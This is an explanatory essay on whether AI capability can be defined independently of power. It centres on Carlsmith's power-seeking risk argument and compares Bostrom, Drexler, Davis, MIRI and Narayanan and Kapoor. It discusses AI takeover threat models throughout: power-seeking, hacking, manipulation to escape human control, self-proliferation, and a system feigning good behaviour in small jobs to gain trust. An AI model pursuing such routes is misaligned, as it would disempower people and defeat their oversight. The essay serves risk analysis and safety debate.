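# Whether AI capability can be defined independently of the power it confers

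## Carlsmith's definition and the argument it belongs to

Arguments that artificial intelligence (AI) could be catastrophic for humanity usually involve two ideas, capability and power. Capability is what an AI system can do when someone gives it a task and the means to attempt it. Power is harder to define, but familiar forms include money, computing resources, weapons and influence over other people. A typical argument begins with a forecast that companies or governments will build very capable systems and ends with those systems holding power that people used to hold, so its author has to show how capability leads to power.

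How hard that step is to justify depends on what "capable" means. If an author calls a system capable when it is good at the tasks by which people gain power, it is easy to say that capable AI would be powerful, but a critic can fairly ask whether the author has shown this or merely stipulated it. That question doesn't arise if the author defines capability without mentioning power, perhaps as a high score on a wide range of mental tests, but the author then needs a separate reason to think that such systems would gain power.

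Joseph Carlsmith is the best-known author to define capability through power, in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), a report for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. He defines an existential catastrophe roughly as an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures human civilisation could realistically have.

### The wording of the definition

Carlsmith says that an AI system has advanced capability if it "outperforms the best humans on some set of tasks" that "when performed at advanced levels grant significant power in today's world". His examples are scientific research, engineering, strategy (business, military or political), hacking, and social persuasion or manipulation. He says he wants to single out systems whose power-seeking, if it happened, would be worth taking seriously as a way nearly everyone could be disempowered.

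The definition sets the bar at the best humans, which is higher than the average worker and lower than humanity as a whole. The system only has to clear that bar on "some set" of tasks, so, read literally, the definition would cover a system that beat every human at hacking and was useless at everything else, provided that hacking at that level grants significant power. The "system" can also be many smaller systems working together, so long as they could more or less fully automate the tasks.

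In this definition, the tasks are what grant power. Chess programs have beaten the best human players for decades, but nobody gains much power by playing chess, so a chess program does not have advanced capability. Being able to plan political campaigns better than any human strategist would help a program meet the standard, even if it sat on a disconnected server and nobody ever used it. A system can therefore have advanced capability while holding no power.

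The phrase "in today's world" ties the list of tasks to present conditions. Carlsmith notes that the link between doing a task well and gaining power can shift dramatically as society and technology change. He also does not specify how advanced a performance must be or how much power is "significant". He acknowledges this imprecision but accepts it because he thinks the rest of the discussion does not depend heavily on the details.

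In Carlsmith's report, the dangerous kind of system has advanced capability and two other properties. A system has *agentic planning* if it uses models of the world to make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives. It has *strategic awareness* if those models represent, with reasonable accuracy, what would follow from gaining and keeping power over people and the real-world environment. Carlsmith calls a system with all three properties an APS system (advanced, planning, strategically aware). AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players at Go, counts as a planner under this definition but lacks strategic awareness because it models only the game.

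### The six premises

The definition is part of an argument with six premises about what will be true by 2070. Carlsmith gives each premise a credence, or subjective probability, that assumes the earlier premises are true, so the credences can be multiplied. The last column below gives the running product.

| | Premise | Credence | Running product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | It becomes possible and financially feasible to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
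| 2 | There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3 | It is much harder to build APS systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
| 4 | Some deployed APS systems seek power in unintended ways and with high impact, together causing, say, more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| 5 | This power-seeking grows, in aggregate, until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
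| 6 | That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The product is 5.1%, which Carlsmith rounds to about 5%. He would add perhaps a percentage point or two for catastrophes that do not fit the premises exactly, such as one in which a system that falls short of the APS standard still seeks power.

Carlsmith says at length that the credences are loose. Low-end and high-end guesses for each premise gave totals from about 1% to about 40%, and Carlsmith's central estimate varied between 1% and 10% depending on mood and which considerations were salient. In May 2022 Carlsmith raised the overall estimate to more than 10% in an added note but did not revise the six credences, so their product is now only about half the overall estimate. They are best read as a record of where Carlsmith's doubts lay in 2021.

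Carlsmith doubted some premises more than others. The 65% for feasibility came from forecasts of AI progress, mostly taken from other sources. The report gave a 20% chance that strong incentives would be missing, mainly because the valuable tasks might not require planning and strategic awareness. Carlsmith was much less sure about premise 3, the claim that safe systems are much harder to build than dangerous but attractive ones. Controlling what a trained system aims at looked difficult, but selecting hard against visible power-seeking during training might help a lot, and ordinary testing might expose many of the remaining problems. For premise 4, on deployed systems doing great damage, the main reasons for hope were that smaller accidents would come first and that everyone involved would have strong reasons to avoid a trillion-dollar mistake.

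### Where power enters the argument

Most of the premises use the word "power" or a related word, but they make different claims about it. In premises 3 and 4, the systems *seek* power, which an agent can do without ever getting it. Strategic awareness likewise concerns only what a system understands about power. A system's ability to get power, or its success in getting it, matters in two places.

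Premise 1 involves power through its definition of APS systems. Anyone who accepts that these systems are feasible accepts that people could build machines better than the best humans at tasks that grant significant power. Premise 5 is a claim about an outcome, that nearly all humans permanently lose their power to these systems.

Carlsmith treats a trillion dollars of damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, as far short of humans permanently losing control. Even granting the earlier premises, Carlsmith gives full disempowerment only a 40% probability, because people might still organise an adequate response, especially if AI capabilities rise gradually. Premise 5 also concerns the combined effect of many systems, so it depends only partly on the skill of any single system. *Artificial Intelligence*, a review of arguments for catastrophic risk by Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini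 (2024), lists two further routes to power. Software is easy to copy, so capable AI systems could become very numerous and act together. Humans might also hand over power voluntarily, as when a military lets AI control its drones.

The circularity charge is that premise 5 gets part of its support, unacknowledged, from the definition in premise 1. Settling whether this is true requires a closer look at the logic than a list of premises allows.

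Carlsmith's shorthand can blur the two places. The abstract of the 2021 report replaces the definition with the phrase "relevantly powerful and agentic AI systems", so the systems are described as powerful from the first step. Carlsmith later cut the report to less than half its length, and this version became a chapter in *Essays on Longtermism*, edited by Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad (2025). Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, takes the six premises directly from that chapter, and the first again uses the phrase "relevantly powerful and agentic".

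The definition behind the phrase did not change in substance. In the chapter, advanced capability still means outperforming the best humans at tasks that grant significant power, such as research, strategy, engineering and persuasion. Bales and colleagues, who cited the chapter before it appeared, likewise took from it that the systems need to be highly capable at tasks useful for gaining power, and that no unified notion of general intelligence is required. The chapter's conclusion gives the revised risk estimate, greater than 10%.

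Still, the shorthand affects how people read premise 1. Thorstad lists, as one way to resist the argument, doubting that anyone could build systems "powerful enough to disempower humanity" by 2070. That standard is much more demanding than Carlsmith's definition. A system could outperform the best humans at research and persuasion and be nowhere near able to disempower humanity, and Carlsmith expressly allows that some APS systems might not be very threatening even in aggregate. Someone who reads "relevantly powerful" in Thorstad's way will find premise 1 harder to believe and premise 5 easier, because premise 1 then includes part of what premise 5 would otherwise have to establish.

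### What Carlsmith means by power

In a footnote to the report, Carlsmith explains power as, roughly, whatever helps many kinds of agent pursue many kinds of goal in their environment. Money fits this description, as do the computing resources, energy, skilled labour and social influence that Carlsmith mentions.

Under Carlsmith's definition, what counts as power depends on the environment, as an experiment Carlsmith describes illustrates. OpenAI trained two teams of AI players at hide and seek in a simulated space containing blocks and ramps. The hiders were rewarded only for staying out of sight and the seekers only for seeing them, yet both teams learned to take control of the objects. Hiders locked blocks in place to seal a room, seekers brought ramps to get in, and hiders then learned to seize the ramps first. Control of blocks and ramps was power in this environment because it helped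 both teams, even though their goals were opposed. Carlsmith cautions that the designers seem to have built the environment to see whether tool use would emerge, so the result is weak evidence of how often such behaviour would arise unprompted.

Carlsmith also suggests thinking of power as the number of options open to an agent. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes and, as far as anyone knows, the agent's favourite is equally likely to be any of them. If the agent can bring about three outcomes, it has a 30% chance of being able to get its favourite, and if it can bring about six, the chance is 60%. More options therefore help even when the agent's goal is unknown. Carlsmith thinks "options-seeking" might be a less misleading name than "power-seeking".

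On this account, Carlsmith says, power is useful for achieving objectives "almost by definition". It does not follow that AI systems would pursue power, and Carlsmith calls the claim that misaligned APS systems would generally do so an empirical one. Carlsmith's report gives the example of an AI that manages an electrical grid and, because of a flaw in its objectives, cuts off one of two towns during certain storms. Such a system could be a sophisticated planner and still never consider a plan that involves gaining power. Thorstad similarly argues that money would serve many of Thorstad's goals, but it does not follow that Thorstad would rob a bank, even with no chance of getting caught. Agreement on how much power AI systems could gain would not settle the disagreement about whether they would want it.

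Carlsmith borrows from the philosopher Nick Bostrom a list of things that promote an agent's power to achieve its objectives. The list includes resources, self-preservation and improvements to the agent's own cognitive ability. Skill at research or planning helps almost any agent with almost any goal, so on a broad reading of Carlsmith's gloss on power, some capabilities are already a form of power, regardless of how advanced capability is defined.

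Power in Carlsmith's sense is also not relative to other agents. A new medicine or a cheaper source of energy can give everybody more options, and so more power. Disempowerment in premise 5 is comparative, meaning that humans end up without power relative to the AI systems. AI systems and people can both gain power in Carlsmith's sense, so an increase in what AI systems can do doesn't by itself mean a loss for anyone else.

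### Three kinds of definition

Carlsmith's definition is *power-based* because which tasks count depends on the power they grant. Under one such definition, a system is advanced if it outperforms the best humans at tasks that grant significant power.

A *task-neutral* definition may cover all tasks, a set of mental abilities, or performance across a range of environments, without selecting tasks in this way. A footnote in the Carlsmith report gives an example, in which AI is advanced when unaided machines can do roughly any task better and more cheaply than human workers. Carlsmith would favour this threshold if forced to be more precise, but does not think that AI has to reach it before the danger arises. An argument that starts from a task-neutral definition needs a *bridging premise*, a separate claim that systems with the capability it defines would gain power.

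*Impact-based* definitions describe an AI system by how it changes the world. The standard example is "transformative AI", which Carlsmith takes from Holden Karnofsky. AI is transformative if it causes a transition at least as significant as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Carlsmith agrees that AI that disempowered all humans would be transformative, but does not base the argument on this definition, because such a transformation is "the result, not the cause", and is what the argument is meant to forecast.

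The three definitions can classify the same machine differently. For example, a system on an isolated server might be able to outdo every human at military strategy, hacking and persuasion but be mediocre at most other work. It would have advanced capability by the power-based definition, but it would fail the task-neutral test of doing roughly any task better and more cheaply than people. It also would not be transformative unless someone connected it to the world and the world changed as a result.

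## The case for defining capability by tasks that grant power

The machine on the isolated server shows the appeal of a power-based definition. It is superhuman at a few power-granting tasks and mediocre at most others. If someone connected it to the internet and it began to seek power, its weakness at other tasks would do little to reduce the danger. An author who wants to know whether AI could disempower humanity therefore has a reason to count it among the systems that matter.

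Counting a system as capable under this definition implies nothing about its motives. Thorstad is unconvinced by the leading arguments that AI agents would pursue power to a catastrophic degree, but he could still accept Carlsmith's account of which systems are capable.

Defining the systems by their intelligence would leave open how much power they have, as Carlsmith himself acknowledges. Some writers argue that humans control the fate of chimpanzees because humans are more intelligent, and that people should therefore be wary of building anything more intelligent than themselves. Carlsmith finds this suggestive but points out that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice and have never controlled the fate of mice. The computer scientist Ernest Davis raised a similar objection to Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). *Superintelligence 8*, a set of notes for an online reading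 group on the book, quotes Davis rejecting the assumption that a large gain in intelligence must bring a correspondingly large gain in power. Bostrom had compared a supercomputer's relation to a person with a person's relation to a mouse, and Davis asked what would follow if it were more like an elephant's relation to a mouse.

*Davis on AI capability and motivation*, a reply from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), says that Bostrom was interested in intelligence for its potential to solve practical problems and shape the future, and that any other kind of intelligence presumably has less economic and strategic importance. On this view, people concerned with safety should worry mainly about the power that autonomous machines could exhibit. MIRI also notes that the link from intelligence to power is trivial if "intelligence" just means a particular kind of power. Carlsmith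 in effect accepts this triviality. For him, a system with advanced capability is almost automatically good at things that bring power, and the substance of the argument lies in whether anyone will build such systems and whether they would seek power and get it.

The definition also fits the premise about incentives. People want power-granting tasks done well, so they have a reason to build systems that do them and to act on the results. Carlsmith imagines scientists breeding chimpanzees that are cleverer than humans and trading them food and entertainment for vaccine designs and for military, political and business strategies. Politicians who used the chimpanzees would win elections against those who refused, so people would gradually give the chimpanzees more influence. Nobody would have a comparable reason to give influence to a chimpanzee that was only good at chess.

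### A lower bar than general intelligence

Carlsmith says that advanced capability does not require "human-level AI", "superintelligence" or "AGI" (artificial general intelligence). "Human-level AI" can mean a system that is in some general sense as intelligent as a human, a system that can do whatever a given human can do, or the automation of roughly all work. Superintelligence, as Bostrom defines it, greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually every domain of interest. "AGI" can mean human-level AI, a human-like ability to learn, or a particular method of building systems. Sometimes, Carlsmith says, it means "you know, the big AI thing". Helen Toner, who writes on AI policy, lists several rival definitions of AGI and names this one as a favourite. Carlsmith's standard is also vague, but "AGI" would be no clearer.

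A lower bar matters because AI systems may have very uneven skills. One strong skill can also make up for missing ones. In Bostrom's example, reported in *Superintelligence 8*, a system very good at AI research might use that ability to give itself social skills. Bostrom even thought some skill sets that are strong in only a few narrow areas would be enough to take over much of the accessible universe. That claim assumes an agent that is patient, careful about threats to its own existence and free of opponents, so little follows from it about a contest with humans.

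In the discussion below the notes, one reader worried about a program that only traded on financial markets and came to own a large share of the world's assets. Another replied that the world would close the stock markets for good before it tolerated that. Both assume the same trading skill but disagree about whether it would bring lasting power, and anyone applying a power-based definition to the program would have to settle this.

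An author can avoid such questions by defining capability generally and treating the dangerous traits separately. In *AI Systems of Concern*, Matteucci, Avin and colleagues (2023) plot AI systems on two axes. One is general capability, meaning competence and breadth. The other is Property X, a cluster of traits that includes agency, planning and strategic awareness. It overlaps heavily with the rest of Carlsmith's APS definition. They compare capability to total electricity generation and Property X to carbon emissions. Generating a lot of electricity endangers the climate only if enough of it comes from high-carbon sources. Similarly, they are most concerned about systems that are high on both axes.

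A regulator might find this easier to apply, since nobody has to decide which tasks grant power. But the machine on the isolated server would score low on breadth, so it might look fairly safe on the chart even if it had a lot of Property X.

### Necessary and sufficient conditions

Carlsmith deliberately errs towards a necessary condition for danger, one that every dangerous system meets, though some safe systems may meet it too. He has not heard of a good capability threshold that is both necessary and sufficient, meaning that all dangerous systems and no others meet it, and he doubts that one exists.

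In an argument with several steps, an overly broad definition is less harmful than an overly narrow one, because later premises can discount harmless systems that the definition includes but can't apply to dangerous ones it excludes.

Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 40% chance that someone builds superintelligence, and a further 25% chance that someone builds only weaker systems with advanced capability. The forecaster gives superintelligence a 10% chance of disempowering humanity and the weaker systems a 2% chance. The total risk is then 4% if the argument covers only superintelligence, and 4.5% if it covers advanced capability, which includes the weaker systems.

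A forecaster who adopts the broader definition, however, also needs to lower the chance of disempowerment given that someone builds a qualifying system, in this case from 10% to about 7% (4.5 divided by 65). Keeping the 10% would produce a risk estimate of 6.5%, which is too high. Carlsmith notes that some qualifying systems might not be very threatening and asks readers to bear this in mind when they assign probabilities. He also doesn't treat the condition as strictly necessary, since he makes a small separate allowance for systems that fall short of the APS standard.

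Carlsmith does not say why a threshold that is both necessary and sufficient is so hard to find. A likely reason is that danger depends partly on things outside the system. He says later that success in gaining power depends on the opposition's strength as well as on ability, and that future defenders may have AI of their own. He adds that a system could far outperform the best individual workers and still lose to the best human organisations with the best available technology. The same system could therefore be dangerous in one setting and easy to contain in another, and no threshold based only on its skills would separate the two cases.

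The low bar has another drawback. Carlsmith introduces his argument with a picture of humans building agents much more intelligent than themselves, but he concedes in a footnote that this may require automating human thinking more fully than advanced capability implies. The comparison with humans and chimpanzees would tell us very little about a program that surpassed everyone at hacking but at nothing else.

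### Why Carlsmith does not use "transformative AI"

Carlsmith objects to using "transformative AI" in an argument about catastrophe because the term refers to what AI does to the world and not to what causes that result. The objection matters once someone assigns probabilities. A forecaster estimating the chance of transformative AI would have to include the chance of disempowerment, which they are supposed to work out in the later premises.

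Advanced capability does not have this problem, at least not in the same form. Researchers could in principle test whether a system beats the best humans at hacking or persuasion before it has changed anything outside the laboratory. Carlsmith's definition still refers to power, but only as a property of the tasks.

Other impact-based definitions set an economic threshold. METR, which evaluates AI models, notes that some definitions of AGI are based on economic effects, such as $100 billion in profits or 10% growth in the world economy, rather than capabilities. Such a threshold could be a poor measure of danger, because a company might earn enormous profits from systems that posed no threat to anyone, and Carlsmith points out that AI could disempower humans without economic growth reaching any particular rate.

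He could not keep impact out of the evidence so easily. The forecasts that Carlsmith cites for premise 1 all concern something other than advanced capability:

- A model by Ajeya Cotra, produced as part of Open Philanthropy's research, gave more than a 65% chance of transformative AI by 2070.
- Users of the forecasting site Metaculus gave 2038 as their median date for the first publicly known AGI.
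- AI experts surveyed in 2017 gave a median chance of more than 30% or more than 50%, depending on the wording, that by 2066 machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. The same experts gave the full automation of labour by that date a chance of only 3% or 10%.

Carlsmith calls the experts' answers notably inconsistent and does not put much weight on the exact figures. Some of the forecasts still set a lower bound on the probability of advanced capability, because machines that could do every task better than people could also do the tasks that grant power. The forecasts set no such bound for APS systems, which also need agentic planning and strategic awareness. His 65% for premise 1 is therefore a judgement informed by forecasts that are not about APS systems.

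A critic of AI takeover scenarios collected various authors' definitions of highly capable AI in an appendix to an online forum post. For Carlsmith's definition, the critic quoted a passage from his report about how easily a system could get computing resources by hacking, buying, renting or manufacturing them. Carlsmith replied that this was not his definition and restated the three APS properties.

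The passage would make a much stronger definition. A system that can easily get large amounts of computing power is already well on the way to being powerful, and a system can have all three APS properties without being able to do that. In the report, access to computing resources is one factor that would affect whether power-seeking succeeds.

### Bostrom's list and a later one for testing models

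Carlsmith acknowledges that his account of how AI might gain power draws on chapter 6 of Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. According to *Superintelligence 8*, Bostrom describes six "cognitive superpowers" that could be particularly important to an AI trying to take over the world. Intelligence amplification would let the AI make itself more intelligent. Strategizing would help it reach distant goals and overcome opposition, and social manipulation would help it win support and escape human control. Hacking would let it steal hardware, money and infrastructure. Technology research would let it create military force, surveillance or space transport, and economic productivity would let it earn money for the takeover. An ability counts as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined abilities of the rest of civilisation, so only one agent can hold it at a time.

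Nearly a decade later, a similar list appeared in a paper by Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023), who included staff of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* proposed that developers test before release whether a model could cause extreme harm, for example tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. It lists nine dangerous capabilities and says that most of them are useful for exerting influence or threatening security. It also includes the widespread disempowerment of human-led organisations among the extreme risks, citing Carlsmith.

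The table matches the three lists as closely as their wording allows.

| Task | Superpowers (2014) | Examples of advanced capability (2021) | Dangerous capabilities (2023) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improving AI | Intelligence amplification | Not listed separately | AI development |
| Strategy | Strategizing | Business, military and political strategy | Political strategy; long-horizon planning |
| Influencing people | Social manipulation | Persuasion and manipulation | Persuasion and manipulation; deception |
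| Breaking into computers | Hacking | Hacking | Cyber-offence |
| Research and technology | Technology research | Scientific research; engineering | Weapons acquisition |
| Making money | Economic productivity | Business strategy, in part | Self-proliferation, in part |
| Escaping and spreading | A use of hacking and manipulation | Not listed | Self-proliferation |
| Knowing its own situation | Not listed | Not listed | Situational awareness |

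Strategy, persuasion and hacking appear on all three lists under almost the same names. This is some evidence that people can give a reasonably stable answer to which skills bring power, although the lists are not independent and their authors belong to overlapping circles.

Each list requires less of the AI than the one before. Bostrom compares the AI with the rest of civilisation and Carlsmith compares it with the best humans, while Shevlane and colleagues mostly describe what a model can do without comparing it with anyone. For example, a model qualifies if it can give usable instructions for building a biological weapon, even if human experts could give better ones. Shevlane and colleagues set this lower standard partly because they are also worried about people misusing the model. They point out that the user, hired workers or other AI systems can supply skills that the model lacks.

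They also use a different kind of threshold. Their rule of thumb is to treat a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be *sufficient* for extreme harm, assuming that someone misused it or that its goals were bad. Carlsmith's condition would include many models that fall below this threshold. A company deciding whether to release a model needs to know whether that model could do great harm, while Carlsmith needs a category that covers nearly every system that might.

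The newer list also combines things that Carlsmith separates. Long-horizon planning is close to what he calls agentic planning, which he treats as a property distinct from capability. Self-proliferation includes earning money and using it to rent computing resources and run other AI systems, so a model that passed such a test would have gained some power in the process. Shevlane and colleagues also leave out generally useful skills, such as understanding text and browsing the internet, even though they accept that these could help a model gain influence or avoid oversight. A model that could not understand text would struggle with almost everything on the list. Choosing which tasks count as power-granting is therefore partly a matter of judgement.

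### When the list of tasks changes

The power that a task brings can shift, as an example about translation with invented numbers shows. Ten equally good exporters compete for 100 foreign contracts a year, and each wins ten. One of them gets a program that translates better than the best human translators, almost instantly and at almost no cost. That firm can bid in every language while its rivals wait for their translators. It wins 40 contracts, and the other nine firms win fewer than seven each on average. A few years later, all ten firms have the program. Trade has become easier, so there are now 150 contracts a year, and each firm wins 15.

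The program still translates as well as it did at the beginning, but the first firm no longer has any advantage over its rivals. It still wins 15 contracts instead of the original ten. Since power in Carlsmith's sense is not relative to other agents, translation still gives the firm more power than it had before anyone owned the program. But the firm has lost its power over the competition, which is the kind that matters most for disempowerment.

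Carlsmith makes the related point that a system's hacking ability should be judged by how it would fare against the computer defences of its own time, rather than by its absolute skill. A program that could break into most networks in 2021 might fail against defenders who had already used a similar program to find and fix their weaknesses.

The words "in today's world" do not fully solve this problem. If "today" means 2021, the list of tasks is fixed, and it may come to include skills that no longer bring much power, which is fairly harmless because later premises can allow for it. The list may also omit skills that become more important. Carlsmith expects that AI systems could control automated factories, vehicles and weapons more easily than equipment that needs human workers, and that the world may have much more automated infrastructure by the time anyone builds APS systems. Skill at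 running automated equipment might then bring far more power than it did in 2021. A fixed list that left out this skill would miss some dangerous systems, so the condition would no longer be close to necessary.

If "today" instead means when someone applies the definition, the list can stay current. But then nobody can tell from test results alone whether a future system has advanced capability. Anyone judging it also needs to know what other people and other AI systems can do by then, and a forecaster working decades ahead has to guess at both.

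## The case for keeping capability and power apart

Whether a system has advanced capability depends partly on what everyone else can do by the time someone builds it. One way to deal with this is to describe the system's skills on their own, then ask separately how much power those skills would bring in the world as it is. The engineer K. Eric Drexler proposed this kind of split in reply to Bostrom's account of cognitive superpowers.

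### Supercapabilities and superpowers

As Drexler points out in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Bostrom explains the word "superpower" twice. He first writes that a system has a superpower if it "sufficiently excels" at one of the six tasks on his list, and that a full-blown superintelligence would greatly excel at all six. Eleven pages later, he adds that the system must far outdo the rest of civilisation combined. A reader who stops at the first explanation will think that superintelligence and superpowers arrive together.

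That comparison means that at most one agent can hold each superpower. Suppose system A is better at hacking than everyone else combined. Any other system B is then worse than A, so it cannot be better than a group that includes A. If the world had ten equally good hackers, nobody would hold the superpower, because each would fall far short of the other nine combined.

Drexler distinguishes a *supercapability*, a skill that is enormous by present standards, from a *superpower*, a skill far beyond what competitors have at the time. Drexler says superintelligence reliably leads to supercapabilities. A superpower also requires one party to be far ahead of all the others, a situation that may not arise. An ordinary modern army would have been unbeatable in the thirteenth century, but it isn't today because most armies it might fight are also modern.

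### The same program in two worlds

An example from hacking, with invented figures, shows the difference between capability and power. Suppose a program can find 1,000 serious flaws in the software that runs banks, hospitals and power stations. In the first scenario, nothing else comes close to it. Human security teams, with all their tools, have found and repaired 100 of the flaws, so the program can exploit the other 900. In the second, the defenders have been running an equally good program for a year. They have found the same 1,000 flaws and repaired 980, so the first program can exploit only 20.

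The program is equally skilled in both worlds and would score the same in a laboratory test on the original software. It has a superpower only in the first world, because in the second the defenders' program matches it.

A system without a superpower can still be dangerous. Bostrom's definition compares totals, but for some kinds of harm the weakest point matters more than the total. An attacker needs only one way in, and the 20 remaining flaws might include one at a power station.

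The second world is also safer only if the rival systems defend it. If they sided with the attacker, their skill would make things worse, though Drexler thinks such collusion is fragile and easy to disrupt. It also matters which systems count as one agent. A thousand copies of a program, run by a thousand companies, are rivals if each serves its owner, but they are in effect one agent if they pursue a shared goal together. In a later essay, *Why intelligence isn’t a thing*, Drexler describes current AI as a pool of resources that people can copy and combine, not a distinct intelligent entity. If that is right, the power belongs to whoever directs the pool.

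Drexler expects the world's total AI capacity to greatly exceed that of any single system, because many groups work on AI and can train and run any given design many times. But he does not rule out a large gap between the leader and the runner-up. AI systems that do AI research could open such a gap, and the leader's private tools could widen it.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the leading developer's capability starts at 100 and doubles every month, while ten rivals each start at 90 and double every two months. After six months the leader has 6,400 and each rival has 720. The leader is far ahead of any single rival, but the ten together have 7,200, so it still has no superpower. After eight months the leader has 25,600 and the rivals have a combined 14,400, so the leader arguably has one. Capabilities don't really add up like this, especially in strategy, where combining ten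 mediocre plans doesn't produce a good one. Still, in this example an initial lead of about 11% becomes a strategic advantage even though the rivals keep improving.

Drexler's main hope is that people will prepare before dangerous agents appear. They could use superintelligent systems to design attacks and defences and test them against each other in simulation, under assumptions that favour the attackers. They could then deploy the defences that worked, with ample resources, and watch for anyone building up threatening physical capabilities. Drexler writes that "in a prepared world, mere superintelligence would not confer superpowers," and notes that some operating systems already come with mathematical proofs of their security.

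The plan works only if the defences come first, nobody obstructs the preparation, and governments accept surveillance on a scale that would itself give someone a great deal of power. Drexler sets aside most questions about human perceptions and choices, and admits that the sketch raises more questions than he can explore in it. Even if the plan fails, the distinction between capability and power holds as long as a superintelligence without superpowers is possible, as in the second hacking world.

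### Whether intelligence brings power

Drexler grants that superintelligence would bring enormous skill. Ernest Davis questions how much power a gain in intelligence would bring. Bostrom observes that a fairly small increase in brain size and complexity gave humans a spectacular gain in physical power. Davis replies in *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence* (2014) that a much larger increase before humans appeared had no such effect.

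Both observations can be true, and together they suggest that power depends on something besides the size and complexity of a brain, perhaps language or the ability to build on other people's knowledge. Nobody knows whether a similar threshold lies ahead for AI systems.

Davis also argues that faster hardware only saves time, because a slower machine can do whatever a faster one can if people are willing to wait. MIRI answers that saving time is what would make such a system formidable. A community of AI scientists that thought a million times faster than humans could make about 115 years of intellectual progress in an hour and 2,700 in a day. MIRI compares this with sending someone a thousand years into the past with all the modern knowledge and technology they wanted. That person could conceivably become dominant in wealth and power.

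The time traveller is an awkward example for MIRI because the traveller brings technology. Someone who arrived with the same brain but no equipment would probably find it much harder to dominate anyone. MIRI concedes that if a scientific breakthrough required a massive particle accelerator, the resources to build one might matter more than the AI's thinking speed, and humans would find it easier to monitor and regulate the AI's progress.

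MIRI's better point is that Bostrom's argument requires only that a machine have an advantage over humans as decisive as the one humans have over chimpanzees. Power need not rise in proportion to intelligence, and the machine need not be omnipotent. Davis's evidence from brains doesn't rule out such an advantage, but it does show that nobody should assume it.

When asked to define intelligence, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel said it was the ability to achieve one's goals across a wide range of domains. In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, Patel (2026) admits that by this standard Stalin was the most intelligent person who ever lived. If intelligence instead means skill with abstract concepts, the most powerful people don't have the most of it. Patel thinks power comes mainly from having the authority and trust to get many people to collaborate. Richard Trevithick invented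 the high-pressure steam engine and died in poverty, while Britain, which had many people like him, built an empire.

These examples cover a narrow range of minds, since even the cleverest physicist has only one body and about as many working hours as anyone else. A reader who commented on Patel's essay imagined a system with a great physicist's understanding and a politician's social sense, running as thousands of cooperating copies. Patel accepts that a digital mind could have a politician's skills and drives, but expects automated firms to beat everyone else through ordinary capitalist competition, rather than one AI to win by outthinking them. That could still take a lot of power away from most people, though it might go to the firms' owners.

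### Narayanan and Kapoor on tools and control

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor replace the word "intelligence" in this debate with two concepts, capability and power. They define power as "the ability to modify one's environment". They don't define capability where they introduce the distinction, and use the word loosely for what AI systems can do.

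As evidence, Narayanan and Kapoor point out that modern people differ little in biology from their distant ancestors, yet can alter the planet's climate. They attribute the difference to knowledge, tools and technology, and say that modern humans are in a sense "superintelligent" compared with people who lived before technology. Since AI is one of these tools, progress in AI makes its users more capable too. Narayanan and Kapoor see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people acting with its help.

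They allow for exceptions where speed matters. In chess, a human working with a program can hardly do better than follow its advice. They expect few real-world tasks to be like this, and predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Experiments can test both predictions. If they are wrong about a task, the human working with AI on it would, as in chess, add nothing to the quality of the decisions, and would stay in control only by having the final say.

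Narayanan and Kapoor describe the worry about AI in two steps. Rising capability gives AI systems more and more power, and that power leads to humans losing control. They accept that capabilities are likely to increase indefinitely. They say people who fear superintelligence are pessimistic about keeping capable systems from gaining power, and so rely on alignment, which here means preventing very powerful systems from acting against human interests. Narayanan and Kapoor are more optimistic and want to stop capable systems from acquiring dangerous amounts of power.

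Many methods for limiting an AI's power come from ordinary engineering. Under the rule of *least privilege* in computer security, a program gets access only to what it needs for its task. Circuit breakers stop a system when it crosses a safety threshold, and designers can make its actions reversible. Proponents of keeping capability and power apart don't want a person to approve every decision an AI makes, because the person would start approving decisions without checking them or the firm would lose out to a less careful competitor. They also expect organisations to hand over power gradually. For example, if a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible tried to steal them, its owners would shut it down long before they would have trusted it with anything important.

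This kind of screening catches systems that fail visibly. It would miss a system that behaved well in small jobs in order to get bigger ones, and skill at strategy would help a system pass. Narayanan and Kapoor treat deception as an engineering problem, and note that defenders can examine a system's internals and use AI to help them. In a follow-up that September, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they said that controlling AI without aligning it did not seem particularly hard. But their analysis leaves out military AI, and armed forces may have some of the strongest reasons to give AI power.

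### What changed by November 2026

Narayanan and Kapoor have since revised part of this position. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call advanced AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. They still think the pace of societal change will depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on capabilities.

They chart views about AI by how seriously people take two things, AI's potential to transform society and the bottlenecks between its capabilities and its effects. Technological determinists take only AI's potential seriously, because they expect superintelligence to remove the bottlenecks. The authors put many AI executives in this group, along with some of the industry's strongest critics, who see slowing capabilities as the main way to keep society safe. People in the opposite corner treat existing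 institutions as fixed and want technology to fit around them. The authors say they take both the technology and the bottlenecks seriously.

The clearest change concerns recursive self-improvement, in which AI automates AI research. In the September 2025 guide, Narayanan and Kapoor said they had written little about it because a better technical design could not remove obstacles outside the system. They also thought the field was nowhere close to self-improvement. By November 2026 they took it seriously enough to want regular measurements as an early warning. In their first tests, expert reviewers firmly rejected the papers that frontier agents produced when they attempted open-ended AI research. Kapoor and colleagues contrast this with rapid progress on tasks where success is easy to verify. Their new interest in self-improvement brings them closer to Drexler, who had named AI research as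 the skill that could open a gap between the leader and everyone else.

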